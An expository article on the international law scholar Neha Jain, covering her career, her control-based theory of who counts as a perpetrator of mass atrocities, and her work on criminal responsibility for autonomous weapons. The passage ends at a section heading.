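# Neha Jain: career and work in international criminal law

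## From Bangalore and Oxford to Minnesota, Florence and Northwestern

Neha Jain is a scholar of international law at Northwestern University. Much of her work is in international criminal law, under which individuals stand trial for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. She also writes on human rights, citizenship and statelessness. Her Northwestern Pritzker School of Law faculty profile, *Neha Jain*, lists her as Professor of Law and deputy director of Northwestern's Buffett Institute for Global Affairs. The University of Copenhagen has also given her a permanent visiting professorship at its centre for global mobility law, MOBILE, which announced the post in May 2024 (MOBILE, 2024). In April 2026 she and Harlan Cohen of Fordham University began a term as editors-in-chief of the *American Journal of International Law*. The Dean Rusk International Law Center at the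 University of Georgia reported their election.

### The law she works on

Most international law binds states, but international criminal law applies to individuals and can send them to prison. Two courts matter most for Jain's work. The UN Security Council set up the Yugoslavia tribunal in 1993 to try crimes from the wars that broke up that country, and its judges had to work out a good deal of the law as they went. The International Criminal Court (ICC), a permanent court in The Hague, began work in 2002 under a treaty called the Rome Statute. Hybrid courts mix national and international judges and staff, and a large part of Jain's early writing is about one in Cambodia.

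Suppose a minister plans to empty a district of one ethnic group. A colonel passes the orders down, a clerk supplies a list of names, and a soldier shoots the villagers who refuse to leave. Only the soldier has physically killed anyone. To convict the others of the killings, a court needs a mode of liability, a legal rule that links a defendant to a crime based on conduct such as committing, ordering or assisting it. Some of these rules make the defendant a perpetrator (or principal), which means the court attributes the crime to them as their own. Others make the defendant an accessory, who is liable for contributing to someone else's crime.

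In an ordinary murder, the person with the gun is usually the perpetrator and the helpers are accessories. By that rule, the minister in the example, who seems the guiltiest of the four, would be an accessory to the soldier. Much of Jain's work is an attempt to fix this problem.

A court also needs mens rea, the mental element of a crime. It may be intent (the defendant wants the result), knowledge (the defendant is aware of it), recklessness (the defendant sees a risk and takes it anyway) or negligence (the defendant misses a risk that a reasonable person would have seen). Whether the clerk is guilty at all may depend on what the clerk thought the list was for. In a review of Jain's *Perpetrators and Accessories in International Criminal Law*, Loughnan (2015) describes criminal responsibility broadly as the conditions for holding people to account for their actions, and says that domestic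 scholars in common law countries look to international criminal law for the most serious treatment of it.

### Bangalore, Oxford and Phnom Penh

Jain calls her route into law a "meandering path". In a profile by Northwestern Pritzker School of Law, she traces her interest in international law to moot court, the contests in which students argue invented cases, at the National Law School of India University in Bangalore. She graduated first in her class in 2005. The European University Institute's *Neha Jain*, a curriculum vitae from 2020, gives the fullest dated account of these years. It lists two jobs she held in 2004, before graduating, as a clerk for V.N. Khare, then Chief Justice of India, and as an intern in the treaties division of the foreign ministry.

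Her first listed article, *A Separate Law for Peacekeepers*, came out in the *European Journal of International Law* in 2005. Its subtitle refers to a clash between the Security Council and the ICC, part of a dispute that began in 2002. Article 16 of the Rome Statute lets the Council defer an ICC investigation or prosecution for twelve months. In resolution 1422, the Council used that power in advance for peacekeepers from states that had not joined the court. According to the United Nations account of the debates, many speakers thought the resolution undermined basic principles of international law and was unnecessary because the Statute already had safeguards against frivolous cases. The phrase "a separate law" suggests that Jain shared some of that unease.

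A Rhodes Scholarship took her to Oxford, where she earned a BCL (a master's-level law degree) in 2006 and an MPhil in 2007. She submitted her doctoral thesis in the autumn of 2010 and received her DPhil in 2011. During these years she also edited the *Oxford University Commonwealth Law Journal*, interned at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg and, in 2007, was a legal intern in Phnom Penh with the UN body that assisted the Khmer Rouge trials. For years afterwards, she wrote articles that discussed the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979. The internship may have prompted this interest, but that is an inference from the dates.

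In the first of these articles, *Forced marriage as a crime against humanity*, Jain (2008) asks whether forced marriage is a distinct crime. A court for Sierra Leone had just accepted it as an international crime under the heading of "other inhumane acts", a residual category of crimes against humanity for conduct not listed by name. A definition that also covered arranged marriages would be far too broad. But if forced marriage is only sexual slavery under another name, a separate charge adds nothing, because sexual slavery is already a crime. Jain looks for the elements of the offence by comparing Sierra Leone with Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge.

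The comparison is demanding because the Cambodian regime had set out to destroy the family as a rival for loyalty. It split up relatives when it evacuated the cities, stopped families from eating together and presented itself as the people's parent.

Prosecutors have since won forced marriage cases at the Sierra Leone court, the Cambodian court and the ICC, all charged as "other inhumane acts". In *The Draft Crimes Against Humanity Convention and Forced Marriage*, the Global Justice Center, which reports these cases, wants a planned treaty to name the crime explicitly. Its proposed definition has two parts, which correspond fairly well to the two distinctions Jain sought. Compulsion, by force, threat or a coercive environment, separates the crime from arranged marriage, and the resulting "conjugal union" separates it from sexual slavery.

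### Freiburg, and who should stand trial in Cambodia

From 2008 to 2010, while working on her doctorate, Jain was a research fellow at the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law in Freiburg. Her thesis, *Theorising the Doctrine of Joint Criminal Enterprise in International Criminal Law* (2010), draws on English and German criminal law, as does the book that followed it. According to the Oxford Law Faculty's announcement of the book (2014), the two represent the common law and civil law systems. Her time in Freiburg probably led her to use German law, though she may equally have gone there because the thesis already needed it.

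*Between the Scylla and Charybdis of Prosecution and Reconciliation* (2010), Jain's main article from the Freiburg years, examines when a prosecutor may decline to prosecute for the sake of peace. It focuses on a dispute inside the Cambodian court that the court's odd design made possible. Between 1.7 and 3 million of Cambodia's about 7.3 million people had died under the Khmer Rouge. UN experts had recommended a fully international tribunal because they feared political interference, and had expected some twenty to thirty indictments. The Cambodian government refused, and the compromise was a hybrid court within the Cambodian judiciary, with a majority of Cambodian judges and two prosecutors of equal rank, one Cambodian and one international.

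By 2009 the court had charged five people, and the international prosecutor wanted to investigate more. The Cambodian prosecutor argued that more cases would undermine national reconciliation and go against the spirit of the court's law, and that the court had limited time and money. She did not contest the evidence or the court's jurisdiction in her public statement.

Jain dismisses the last two arguments. Other tribunals had also been short of money and time, but none had treated this as a reason to spare people who bore a high level of responsibility. As for the spirit of the law, the court could try both "senior leaders" and "those most responsible", and so far it had used the second category only for Duch, who ran the S-21 prison, though the category was probably not written for a single defendant.

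The question of reconciliation is harder. The prime minister had warned of civil war, and many people believed that at least two of the new suspects held senior army posts. Jain concedes that the fear is "perhaps not entirely fanciful", but no study supported or refuted it. About 12,000 Cambodians had already come to watch the Duch trial, and she thinks the public might react worse to a court that took political orders.

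Her solution starts from a presumption in favour of prosecution. A prosecutor who wants to hold back must show substantial reasons, which cannot include bad faith, discrimination, or a suspect's political influence or ties to the army. To assess other reasons, she adapts a test from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Alexy treats constitutional rights as principles, which courts should realise as far as possible given everything else at stake, rather than as rules, which either apply or do not. Jain treats peace and criminal accountability as principles too, and her version of the test has three steps.

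1. Suitability. Would dropping the cases in fact promote reconciliation? The Cambodian prosecutor would first have to say what she means by the word, which can cover anything from peaceful coexistence to confession and forgiveness. Jain would give her some leeway here, provided that she has consulted victims, but rules out a "reconciliation" in which perpetrators never acknowledge what they did. The prosecutor would also have to explain why further cases would do harm when the first five had not.
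2. Necessity. Of all the ways to promote reconciliation, is this the one that does least damage to deterrence and the fight against impunity? Jain thinks that the Cambodian case is in serious trouble at this point. The government could have tried public apologies, commissions of inquiry, reparations or help for victims, and had done little beyond absorbing Khmer Rouge fighters into its own forces.
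3. Balancing. The more harm non-prosecution does to deterrence, in Cambodia and elsewhere, the stronger the evidence must be that it serves peace.

The outcome seems to depend more on the presumption than on the test. Jain places the burden of proof on the side that wants to stop the trials, so that side loses if nobody has good evidence on whether more trials would cause unrest. The third step also requires comparing two values that have no common scale. Jain concedes that this may be so, but defends the method as a way to make prosecutors and judges give reasons that others can check. That is a fair defence, but someone who thinks that peace comes first will object to the presumption before applying the test.

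The court's own rules support her position. Three Cambodian and two international judges decided disputes between the prosecutors, and an investigation went ahead unless four of the five voted to stop it. She also argues that criminal courts exist to hold people to account, and that observers expect far too much else of them.

One remark in the article points towards her later work. Jain writes that national prosecutors have an incentive to tell a story in which few people are guilty and powerful institutions bear no blame. This political incentive can affect whom they charge, what evidence they bring, and which modes of liability (theories of criminal responsibility) they use.

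The court fell far short of the experts' twenty or thirty. Hinton (2023) writes in *Was Cambodia's Khmer Rouge Tribunal Worth the Effort?* that it held its last session in September 2022, after long delays, few trials and hundreds of millions in spending. Hinton, an anthropologist who testified there as an expert witness, still defends the decision to take part.

### Washington, Minneapolis, Florence and Illinois

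Jain moved to Georgetown University Law Center in Washington in 2010 as a research fellow and stayed for two years. There she taught a seminar on collective responsibility in tort and criminal law. Tort is the law of civil wrongs, where the usual remedy is compensation, so the pairing raises two questions about the same group, who should pay and who deserves punishment. Her 2014 book is about the second question for mass crimes, and a 2016 chapter covers individual responsibility when a weapon selects its own targets. The link between the seminar and these works is again an inference from their subjects.

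In 2012 she joined the University of Minnesota Law School as an associate professor, teaching criminal law, international law and international criminal law. She received tenure there in 2017. She also held short fellowships at Cambridge in 2015 and at Copenhagen and Stellenbosch in 2016, and made return visits to Freiburg in both years.

In 2017 she was a visiting professional in the ICC's Chambers, where the judges and their legal staff work. Her interest in judicial opinions probably predates the visit, since the first of her articles on them, about dissents, appeared that same year. At most, the visit gave her a closer look at how judges write. Her Phnom Penh internship had been with the UN side of a hybrid court, so by 2017 she had seen two quite different international courts from the inside.

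The European University Institute (EUI), a postgraduate university in Florence, made her Professor of Public International Law in 2019. She became co-director of its Academy of European Law in 2020. According to GLOBALCIT's *Jain, Neha*, she also served as the institute's Dean of Equality, Diversity and Inclusiveness. Minnesota kept her post open on special leave, so the Minnesota and Florence dates on her record overlap until 2023. She was vice-president of the European Society of International Law from 2022 to 2024.

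Northwestern hired her in 2023, and several older biographies are out of date. An EUI page still lists her as a part-time professor there and on leave from Minnesota, and the European Society of International Law's *Neha Jain* still lists her as the society's vice-president. It is less clear whether she still co-directs the Florence academy. Northwestern describes the co-directorship as current, while Salzburg Global's *Neha Jain*, updated in April 2026, describes it as past.

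At Northwestern she teaches international law and international human rights law. In the Northwestern Pritzker School of Law profile, she disagrees with people who dismiss international law as too abstract for the average lawyer, and cites the pandemic, climate change and tariffs as evidence that it affects daily life.

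## Who counts as the perpetrator of a mass crime

Jain's *Perpetrators and Accessories in International Criminal Law* (2014) is mostly about people like the minister in the earlier example, who plans the killings but never fires a shot. Ohlin (2015), a criminal law scholar at Cornell, notes in a review of the book that international courts spend most of their limited time on such defendants, so a lot depends on the legal rule that ties them to the people who did the killing. A court could convict the minister as an accessory, but Jain thinks that label misdescribes what leaders do. She wants a definition of the perpetrator that fits leaders without covering everyone with any connection to the crime.

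The theory takes up the middle part of her 2010 thesis. She returned to it in two articles, *The Control Theory of Perpetration in International Criminal Law* (2011) and *Individual Responsibility for Mass Atrocity* (2013). In the book, she keeps the thesis's main argument but changes her view of one doctrine, JCE III.

### Acts, attitudes and control

The minister is an accessory under an objective test, by which only people who carry out the acts in the legal definition of the crime are perpetrators. This test is easy to apply and is the usual approach in common law countries.

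A subjective test instead classifies defendants by their attitude. Those who wanted the crime as their own are perpetrators, and those who were serving someone else's purpose are accessories. German courts used versions of this test for decades, with some strange results. In one case, a woman drowned her sister's newborn baby in a bathtub at the sister's urging. The court convicted the mother as the perpetrator and the woman who had drowned the child as an accessory. In another, the KGB agent Staschynskij, who had murdered two people on orders, was also held to be only an accessory. Jain reports that German critics thought the "will of a perpetrator" had little to do with psychological reality and gave judges far too much discretion.

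The German jurist Claus Roxin developed the control theory as an alternative to both tests. Under this theory, the perpetrator is whoever controls whether and how the crime occurs. A person can have this control by carrying out the crime personally, by playing an essential part in a joint plan (co-perpetration), or by controlling the person who acts (indirect perpetration). In one German case, two people convinced a psychologically dependent man that a demon called the Cat King would massacre a million people unless he killed a particular victim. He stabbed the victim three times, and the court convicted him and the two who had deceived him of attempted murder. It treated those two as perpetrators because of their hold over him.

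### Joint criminal enterprise

The Yugoslavia tribunal relied heavily on mental states. In the *Tadić* appeal of 1999, its judges held that people "commit" a crime, in the sense of the tribunal's statute, if they take part in a common plan to carry it out. This is joint criminal enterprise (JCE). It always requires a group of people, a common plan that involves a crime, and some participation by the defendant. The required mental element depends on the version:

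- JCE I applies when the members share an intent to commit the crime in question.
- JCE II applies to systems of ill-treatment such as concentration camps. The defendant must know of the system and intend to further it.
- JCE III applies to crimes outside the plan. Members who intended only the original plan are also liable for a further crime by another member, if it was a foreseeable consequence and they willingly took that risk.

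Prosecutors used JCE so often that critics joked that the initials stood for "just convict everyone". Jain objects that JCE can require a smaller contribution than the law requires of someone who merely aids a crime, so the perpetrator and the aider may differ only in what they were thinking. She also finds it hard to say in what sense thousands of people who have never met share a plan or an intent. She considers JCE III the hardest version to defend as a form of perpetration, since it can make people perpetrators of crimes they never intended, based on little more than membership in the group.

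### Why national rules do not fit

National rules on perpetrators mostly assume that a crime involves a few people who are close together in place and time. Jain gives three reasons why this assumption does not hold for international crimes.

In mass crimes, the killers act for a state or some other group project, and they choose victims because they belong to a group. So the leader and the soldier may be guilty of different crimes. A soldier who shoots a villager commits murder, but the shooting becomes part of a genocide only together with many other acts, and the soldier may know nothing of any plan to destroy the group.

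Unlike ordinary murders, mass crimes also conform to the norms around them. In Rwanda in 1994, killing neighbours became something like a civic duty.

Participants in a mass crime act at different levels and for different reasons. By one estimate that Jain cites, more than a million people took part in the Rwandan genocide in some way. The sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes several types of killer, including ideological, fearful, careerist and comradely ones. Even under Argentina's military dictatorship, junior officers had a fair amount of freedom to decide what happened to prisoners after interrogation.

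English law is a poor starting point because it ties perpetration to direct causation. If a sane adult freely decides to shoot, that decision breaks the causal chain back to whoever suggested it. The law makes exceptions for people who act through someone not responsible, such as a child, and some English lawyers would extend these to "semi-innocent" agents, who are guilty of a lesser crime than the person behind them. Jain likes this idea because a court could then treat a leader as the perpetrator of genocide even if the soldier who did the killing is guilty only of murder. But the court would still have to trace causation from one leader to each of thousands of killers, most of whom the leader never met.

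Convicting the leader as an accessory is also difficult when the people who carried out the crimes are guilty of a less serious offence. In *R v Richards* (1974), a woman hired two men to injure her husband badly, but they hurt him only slightly. The court held that she could not be guilty of a more serious offence than theirs. The House of Lords later abandoned that rule, so an English court can convict an accessory of murder when the principal is guilty only of manslaughter. Jain finds it much harder to call someone an accessory to genocide when the supposed principals have committed only murder or rape.

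### Roxin's machine

German law is more useful to her because Roxin had designed one form of control for state crimes. In 1963 he proposed Organisationsherrschaft, indirect perpetration through control of an organisation whose members carry out the crimes. Two of his examples were Staschynskij and Adolf Eichmann, who managed the deportation of Jews to the extermination camps. The people who carried out such killings had usually been neither deceived nor coerced. Records from the Nazi period showed that nobody risked execution for refusing to kill. Because the killers were fully responsible for their acts, the ordinary forms of indirect perpetration did not apply.

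Roxin's answer was that the leader controls the organisation rather than the individual killer. The leader presses a button, and if one member refuses, another steps in. Jain lists three conditions for this:

1. The organisation has a tight hierarchy.
2. Its members are interchangeable.
3. It operates outside the law, so that no higher rule gets in the way of a criminal order.

Together they are supposed to produce automatic compliance, which Ohlin lists as a condition in its own right.

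The German Federal Court of Justice adopted a version of the theory in 1994, in a case about shootings at the border between East and West Germany. It treated members of East Germany's National Defence Council as perpetrators even though the guards who fired were themselves guilty. The court also loosened the theory by relying partly on the guards' readiness to carry out orders and by saying that the theory could also apply to business-like organisations.

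### What Jain changes

Jain keeps the idea of control through an organisation but drops much of the theory built around it. In her view, most mass crimes lack a tight hierarchy in which orders automatically lead to crimes. Many killings are spontaneous or opportunistic, and some leaders deliberately encourage this.

Jain has similar doubts about whether an organisation's members are interchangeable. An expert in poison gas is hard to replace, and only a few guards stood at any one point on the German border when somebody tried to cross. Treating killers as cogs is also in tension with convicting them as free agents. Jain thinks courts can ease this tension by holding the soldier and the leader responsible for separate wrongs, the soldier for a particular murder and the leader for the organised crime it was part of.

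Jain finds detachment from the law the most useful condition, but she changes its meaning. The German scholar Kai Ambos had objected that in Argentina and Chile the state committed crimes in the name of the law, and that this made obedience more certain. Jain replies that Roxin seems to have had a higher moral law in mind. She takes detachment to mean a climate in which ordinary people find atrocities permissible, whether or not the written law allows them.

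Her own theory has three objective elements:

1. The defendant consciously creates, operates or uses the framework that produces the crimes.
2. There is an apparatus through which the defendant can set events in motion. It can be a loose network, and the killers need not belong to it, but their crimes must have more than a trivial connection to it.
3. The individual crimes conform to the prevailing social norm.

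For Jain, a perpetrator exercises control by setting up the machinery for the killing, and need not be able to stop it afterwards. She borrows an image from the legal scholar Mark Osiel, of a watchmaker who attaches a bomb to a clock, winds it up and walks away. The watchmaker could not stop the explosion later and may not know who will die, but is plainly responsible.

Suppose a man kills his neighbour to get his land. He takes orders from nobody, but government radio has been telling his ethnic group to eliminate the neighbour's group, and a militia has handed out weapons in the village. On Jain's theory, the leaders who used the radio and the militia for this purpose can still be perpetrators of the wider crime to which the killing belongs. A journalist who writes hateful speeches for the militia but has no authority over it is an instigator and therefore an accessory.

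The mental element is a "double intent". Defendants must have the full mens rea for each crime charged, including the special intent to destroy a group if the charge is genocide. They must also know of the circumstances that give them control, such as their authority and the permissive climate.

It is unclear how strict the second part is. Ohlin praises the book for requiring knowledge and concludes that *dolus eventualis* would not be enough. This is a civil law standard close to recklessness, under which a person sees that a result is possible and accepts it. In her thesis, Jain has nearly the same passage about knowledge but then accepts *dolus eventualis* for the control elements. Either she tightened the rule for the book, or Ohlin reads the book as stricter than it is.

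### Katanga and Ngudjolo

Jain tests the theory on the ICC case against Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui, alleged leaders of two militias in Ituri, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. The charges concerned an attack on the village of Bogoro in early 2003 and included murder, rape, sexual slavery, pillage and the use of child soldiers.

The ICC's pre-trial judges relied on Roxin when they allowed the case to go to trial in 2008. The Rome Statute covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, even if that other person is also criminally responsible. According to extracts published by the Case Matrix Network, the judges thought this wording was aimed at control over an organisation. They combined it with co-perpetration to form "indirect co-perpetration", under which each man could answer for the other's fighters as well as his own.

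As evidence of the hierarchy, the judges cited camps with their own commanders, a structure of sectors and battalions, and orders given by radio. As evidence of automatic compliance, they cited a large supply of interchangeable soldiers who were young, brutally trained and loyal to leaders of their own ethnic group.

Jain thinks both men could also be perpetrators on her theory, but for different reasons. She would look at what they did to bring about the attack. The judges had evidence that the two had met, planned the attack, passed the plan to their commanders and distributed weapons. The militias would be the apparatus, whether or not they were rigid. As evidence of the social norm, she cites the ethnic conflict in Ituri, the conditioning of child soldiers and the military parades with songs full of hate. A prosecutor would no longer have to prove that the soldiers were replaceable or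 obeyed automatically, but would need a more detailed account of each man's part in the planning.

At trial, both prosecutions for indirect co-perpetration failed. The judges separated the two cases and acquitted Ngudjolo in December 2012 because the evidence did not prove that he had commanded the fighters at the time of the attack. They moved Katanga's charges to the provision on contributing to a group crime. They convicted him in March 2014 as an accessory to murder, pillage and other crimes, and he received a twelve-year sentence. They did not find adequate proof that his militia had been an organised apparatus of power at the time, or that he had controlled its crimes.

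Jain's version would have made the question of organisation much easier for the prosecution. It might not have changed the verdict, since she too requires proof that the defendant used the apparatus to bring about the crimes. No theory of perpetration helps the prosecution if the court is not convinced that the alleged leader was in charge.

### What remains of JCE

Jain keeps part of the doctrine of joint criminal enterprise (JCE). She accepts JCE I, its basic form, as a form of perpetration for leaders who work together, but only where it amounts to co-perpetration. The leaders must have a real mutual understanding, and each defendant's contribution must be important enough to give that defendant a share of the control.

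In Jain's account, JCE II becomes a limited form of accessory liability. Loughnan reports that, in the book, the common plan requires more than acquiescence and must include the physical perpetrators. A hard case is a concentration camp cook who knows what the camp is for. In her thesis, Jain accepts that the cook may be liable. This is less harsh when the cook is an accessory rather than a perpetrator of genocide, and the law requires only that the cook stop helping.

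In her thesis, Jain retained JCE III in the same way. She argued that people in groups strengthen each other's resolve, so anyone who joins a criminal group raises the risk of further crimes. A person who joins a campaign to drive an ethnic group out of a region can hardly be surprised by rape and torture. She added that the further crime must not differ fundamentally from what the defendant foresaw.

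By the time of the book, Jain had changed her mind. According to Loughnan, she now wanted to abandon JCE III because of its "insecure foundations" in criminal law theory. The review doesn't explain her reasons further, but some of the difficulties were already in her thesis. German law had no strict equivalent, English scholars disagreed about whether the similar English rule was a separate form of liability, and Jain admitted that her argument from risk needed more support from social science. The change looks right in hindsight, because in 2016 the UK Supreme Court abandoned the English rule in *R v Jogee*, holding that the courts had taken a wrong turn.

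### Is it still control?

Ohlin describes Jain's theory as a set of "friendly amendments" to Roxin's, which seems to understate the change. In Roxin's theory, a leader has control because if one subordinate refuses an order, another will carry it out. Jain removes that guarantee but still requires a high degree of certainty that the crime will follow, higher than in ordinary instigation. Most of that certainty must then come from the social climate, which the leader may have exploited but not created.

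This leaves her open to an objection that Judge Howard Morrison made at the ICC in 2021. Morrison thought the control theory had become so flexible that courts could apply it to loosely organised groups and to people whose power over the crimes was doubtful. Just Security's *The ICC Ntaganda Appeals Judgment* (2021) sets out his opinion. Jain includes loose groups deliberately, because many mass crimes involve them. Her safeguards are the defendant's position in the apparatus, conscious use of it, and the double intent. These probably exclude the journalist, but a charismatic preacher with a large following and no formal post would be a much harder case.

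Loughnan finds the book exhaustive and principled, but thinks it discusses the political and social setting of mass crimes only at the margins, and that new ideas about collective action might achieve more than careful work on national doctrines. The first criticism is a little unfair, because Jain's theory makes the social norm an element of liability. But Jain concedes that this element would require judges to decide complicated questions of history and politics. It may also exclude too much, since the commander of a small, secret death squad could have complete control of its members in a society that would be horrified to learn of it.

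Ohlin has defended a rival approach. In *Joint Intentions to Commit International Crimes* (2011), he argued that the courts had overreacted to the faults of JCE, and that they should drop JCE III and develop a better account of what it means to intend a crime together, rather than turn to control. He defended subjective theories again in *Searching for the Hinterman* (2014). In her book, Jain moves closer to him on JCE III, but she still thinks that a perpetrator must have had a central role in the crime as well as the intent to commit it.

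A more basic question is whether the label "perpetrator" matters. The Rome Statute does not set lower sentences for accessories, and judges can consider a defendant's role at sentencing. Just Security criticises ICC judges for assuming that perpetrators are always more blameworthy. Jain thinks labels matter regardless of sentence length, because a conviction should accurately describe to the public what the defendant did. She thinks this matters more in trials that are also supposed to leave a historical record. This is a good reason to care about labels, though the public may not learn much from one as technical as "indirect co-perpetrator".

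In *Assessing the Control Theory* (2013), Ohlin, Elies van Sliedregt and Thomas Weigend treated Ngudjolo's acquittal and the possible change to Katanga's charges as signs that the theory was in trouble. In their abstract, reprinted in Opinio Juris' *Ohlin, Van Sliedregt, and Weigend on the Control Theory of Perpetration*, they ask the ICC's Appeals Chamber to reconsider or improve the theory. Ngudjolo's acquittal, at least, is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because the case against him failed on the facts.

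The Appeals Chamber has kept the theory, despite disagreement among its judges. In March 2021 it upheld the conviction and thirty-year sentence of Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia leader, mostly for indirect co-perpetration. Two of the five judges, Morrison and Chile Eboe-Osuji, rejected that doctrine as a misreading of the Statute, although Morrison still supported the conviction. Judge Ibáñez, from Peru, where the criminal law already uses Roxin's theory, wrote separately to defend the doctrine. Just Security expected prosecutors to start looking for alternatives. But in December 2022 the Appeals Chamber also upheld the conviction of Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, which rested partly on the same doctrine. The version it upheld in these appeals still relies on an organised structure of power, so it is closer to Roxin's theory than to Jain's.

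## Who answers for an autonomous weapon

Jain's 2014 book is about leaders who commit crimes through other people. In 2016, she published a chapter about commanders who use autonomous weapons systems (AWS), which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. If an AWS kills civilians, there is no soldier to put on trial, and the commander who sent it may have had no idea it would.

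The chapter appeared in a book that came out of a research project at the European University Institute (EUI). The EUI's *Law and Policy for Autonomous Military Systems Workshop* (2013) brought together a small group of experts in Florence on 6 March to set the project's agenda. One concern on the programme was that these systems cannot easily be held responsible for what they do, and may also make it harder to hold the people around them responsible. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Bhuta, Beck and colleagues trace the book to a second EUI workshop in April 2014.

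Nehal Bhuta, the first-named editor, was then the EUI's Professor of Public International Law and co-director of its Academy of European Law, titles Jain later held. Jain contributed to the book from Minnesota. There seems to be no public record of whether she attended either workshop, and she has apparently never explained publicly why she took up the subject.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the classic statement of the problem in 2007. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher 2017) quotes it at the start of a detailed account of Jain's chapter. Sparrow argued that the more autonomous a weapon becomes, the less fair it is to blame its designers or the officer who orders its use. Nobody can punish the machine. An army could insist that the officer take the blame, but the officer would then sometimes answer for actions "over which they had no control".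 So Sparrow thought using these weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer.

Jain (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, agrees that blaming the machine will be difficult. The machine has "no soul to be damned and no body to be kicked", and it arguably cannot act in a way that deserves punishment. But she points out that similar difficulties have arisen in criminal law before, with groups, corporations, dangerous animals, children and the insane.

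She also thinks several people could be responsible for what the weapon does. She takes her list from Christof Heyns, then a UN Special Rapporteur: programmers, the people who build or sell the hardware, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapon and the politicians who authorise it. These people do such different things that no single account of responsibility covers them all.

Jain distinguishes two senses of "autonomous". A machine with strong autonomy acts for its own reasons and in light of its own experience, so it resembles a person, though perhaps not one who can bear blame. A machine with emergent autonomy has no will of its own, but its behaviour is hard to predict because it depends on what its sensors pick up and on the probabilistic reasoning it uses to learn and correct errors. Legal rules about using or supervising other people fit strong autonomy fairly well but are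 harder to apply to emergent autonomy.

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to destroy armoured vehicles on a road outside a town. The drone, which has passed its tests, mistakes a line of tractors for armoured vehicles and kills thirty villagers riding on them. Who, if anyone, has committed a crime?

### Acting through a machine

Criminal law has long dealt with people who get someone else to kill for them. In Danaher's example, Grace mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. The boy is innocent, and Grace is the principal under the common law rule of innocent agency.

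Civil law systems reach the same result through indirect perpetration. German lawyers call the person behind the crime the Hintermann and the person who carries it out the Vordermann. (Danaher accidentally swaps the two terms.) The Hintermann may control the Vordermann by coercion, by exploiting a mistake, or through an organisation. Jain reworked the last of these forms of control in her 2014 book.

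A strongly autonomous drone could take the place of Grace's son. If the commander sent the drone intending to kill the villagers, it would be no defence that the drone chose when to fire. The international lawyer Paola Gaeta also favours adapting indirect perpetration to these weapons. Her proposal, as described in Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), treats the weapon as an "unwitting intermediary" and holds the human behind it liable if that person had sufficient control.

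The Rome Statute's rule on crimes committed through another person seems to support this, since that other person need not be criminally responsible. But Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, objects that an AI system is not a person. The drone is literally an instrument, unlike Grace's son, whom she only uses like one. Coco would therefore treat the commander as committing the crime directly, much as if they had pulled a trigger. He admits that this makes little difference, since the commander is a perpetrator either way.

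That seems right for deliberate crimes, which are the easy cases. In the tractor example, the commander wanted to hit armoured vehicles and had no reason to expect anything else. Innocent agency and indirect perpetration traditionally require intent or knowledge, so neither applies.

Sparrow stresses the officer's lack of control, but Jain's book suggests that lack of knowledge is the greater difficulty. Like the watchmaker with the bomb, a commander who knew what the drone would do could not use the loss of control after launch as an excuse. The commander in the example did not know, which is a better excuse.

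### The weapon as a subordinate

Command responsibility, also called superior responsibility, does not require that the commander wanted the crime. Danaher sets out the three elements that Jain identifies:

1. The superior has effective control over a subordinate.
2. The superior knew, or had reason to know, of the subordinate's crimes.
3. The superior failed to control, prevent or punish them.

Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable for crimes they should have known about, while a civilian superior can be liable only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

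If the drone sends live video and circles for ten minutes before it attacks, and the commander sees farmers on tractors but does not call it off, the second and third elements look easy to prove. If the drone fires within a second of spotting the convoy, and nothing like this has happened before, the commander has no warning and no chance to step in.

The first element is the most disputed. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that command responsibility concerns control over people, which differs in kind from control over a tool. When ICC judges tried the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, they looked for signs of effective control such as the power to promote and discipline members of a force. Most of these signs make sense only for humans. A commander can withdraw a drone or limit where it operates, but the same is true of every other weapon, and those are not considered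 subordinates.

Spadaro has two further objections. Superior responsibility depends on the subordinate committing a crime with the required mens rea, which a machine cannot form. A superior also has a duty to punish the subordinate or refer the case to the authorities, but no one can discipline or prosecute a drone, and Spadaro does not think that reprogramming it or switching it off serves the purposes of punishment. Effective control means the practical ability to carry out these duties, so a commander could never have it over a machine.

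Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) defend the opposite view in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*. They argue that an autonomous cyber weapon works within a system of command much as soldiers do. The commander gives it orders, monitors it, changes its instructions and can replace it. Most of their argument would also apply to a drone.

Buchan and Tsagourias also think a commander can be liable for a weapon's wrongful act even though the weapon has no guilty mind. Similarly, a commander who could have stopped a mentally ill soldier from killing civilians does not escape conviction, even if the soldier does. As for punishment, they argue that a commander can meet the duty to repress crimes by fixing the code or taking the weapon out of service, because the judges in the Bemba trial defined "repress" broadly enough to include restraining or subduing.

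Spadaro answers the example of the mentally ill soldier by arguing that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form the mental element of a crime. This seems the stronger position under current law.

Buchan and Tsagourias argue more convincingly that commanders are guilty of neglecting their own duty, rather than of their subordinates' crimes. That would make the drone's lack of mens rea much less important. But according to a leading commentary cited by Spadaro, most scholars and judges reject this reading, and Coco thinks it could require significant legal development. If the offence is the commander's own neglect, it is also unclear why the drone needs to be a subordinate.

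Even if Buchan and Tsagourias are right, their solution has limits. They accept that commanders are not liable for a rogue weapon that pursues goals outside its orders. They also have doubts about weapons that nobody can contact after launch, such as Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site, which was not connected to the internet.

These criticisms weaken Jain's position less than that of Buchan and Tsagourias. Spadaro lists her among scholars who would change the doctrine to fit machines, separately from those who think it already covers them. Showing that current law lacks a reform does not show that the reform is wrong. But Spadaro also opposes the reform, because it could make whoever is nominally in control liable in every case, regardless of personal fault.

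### What the commander foresaw

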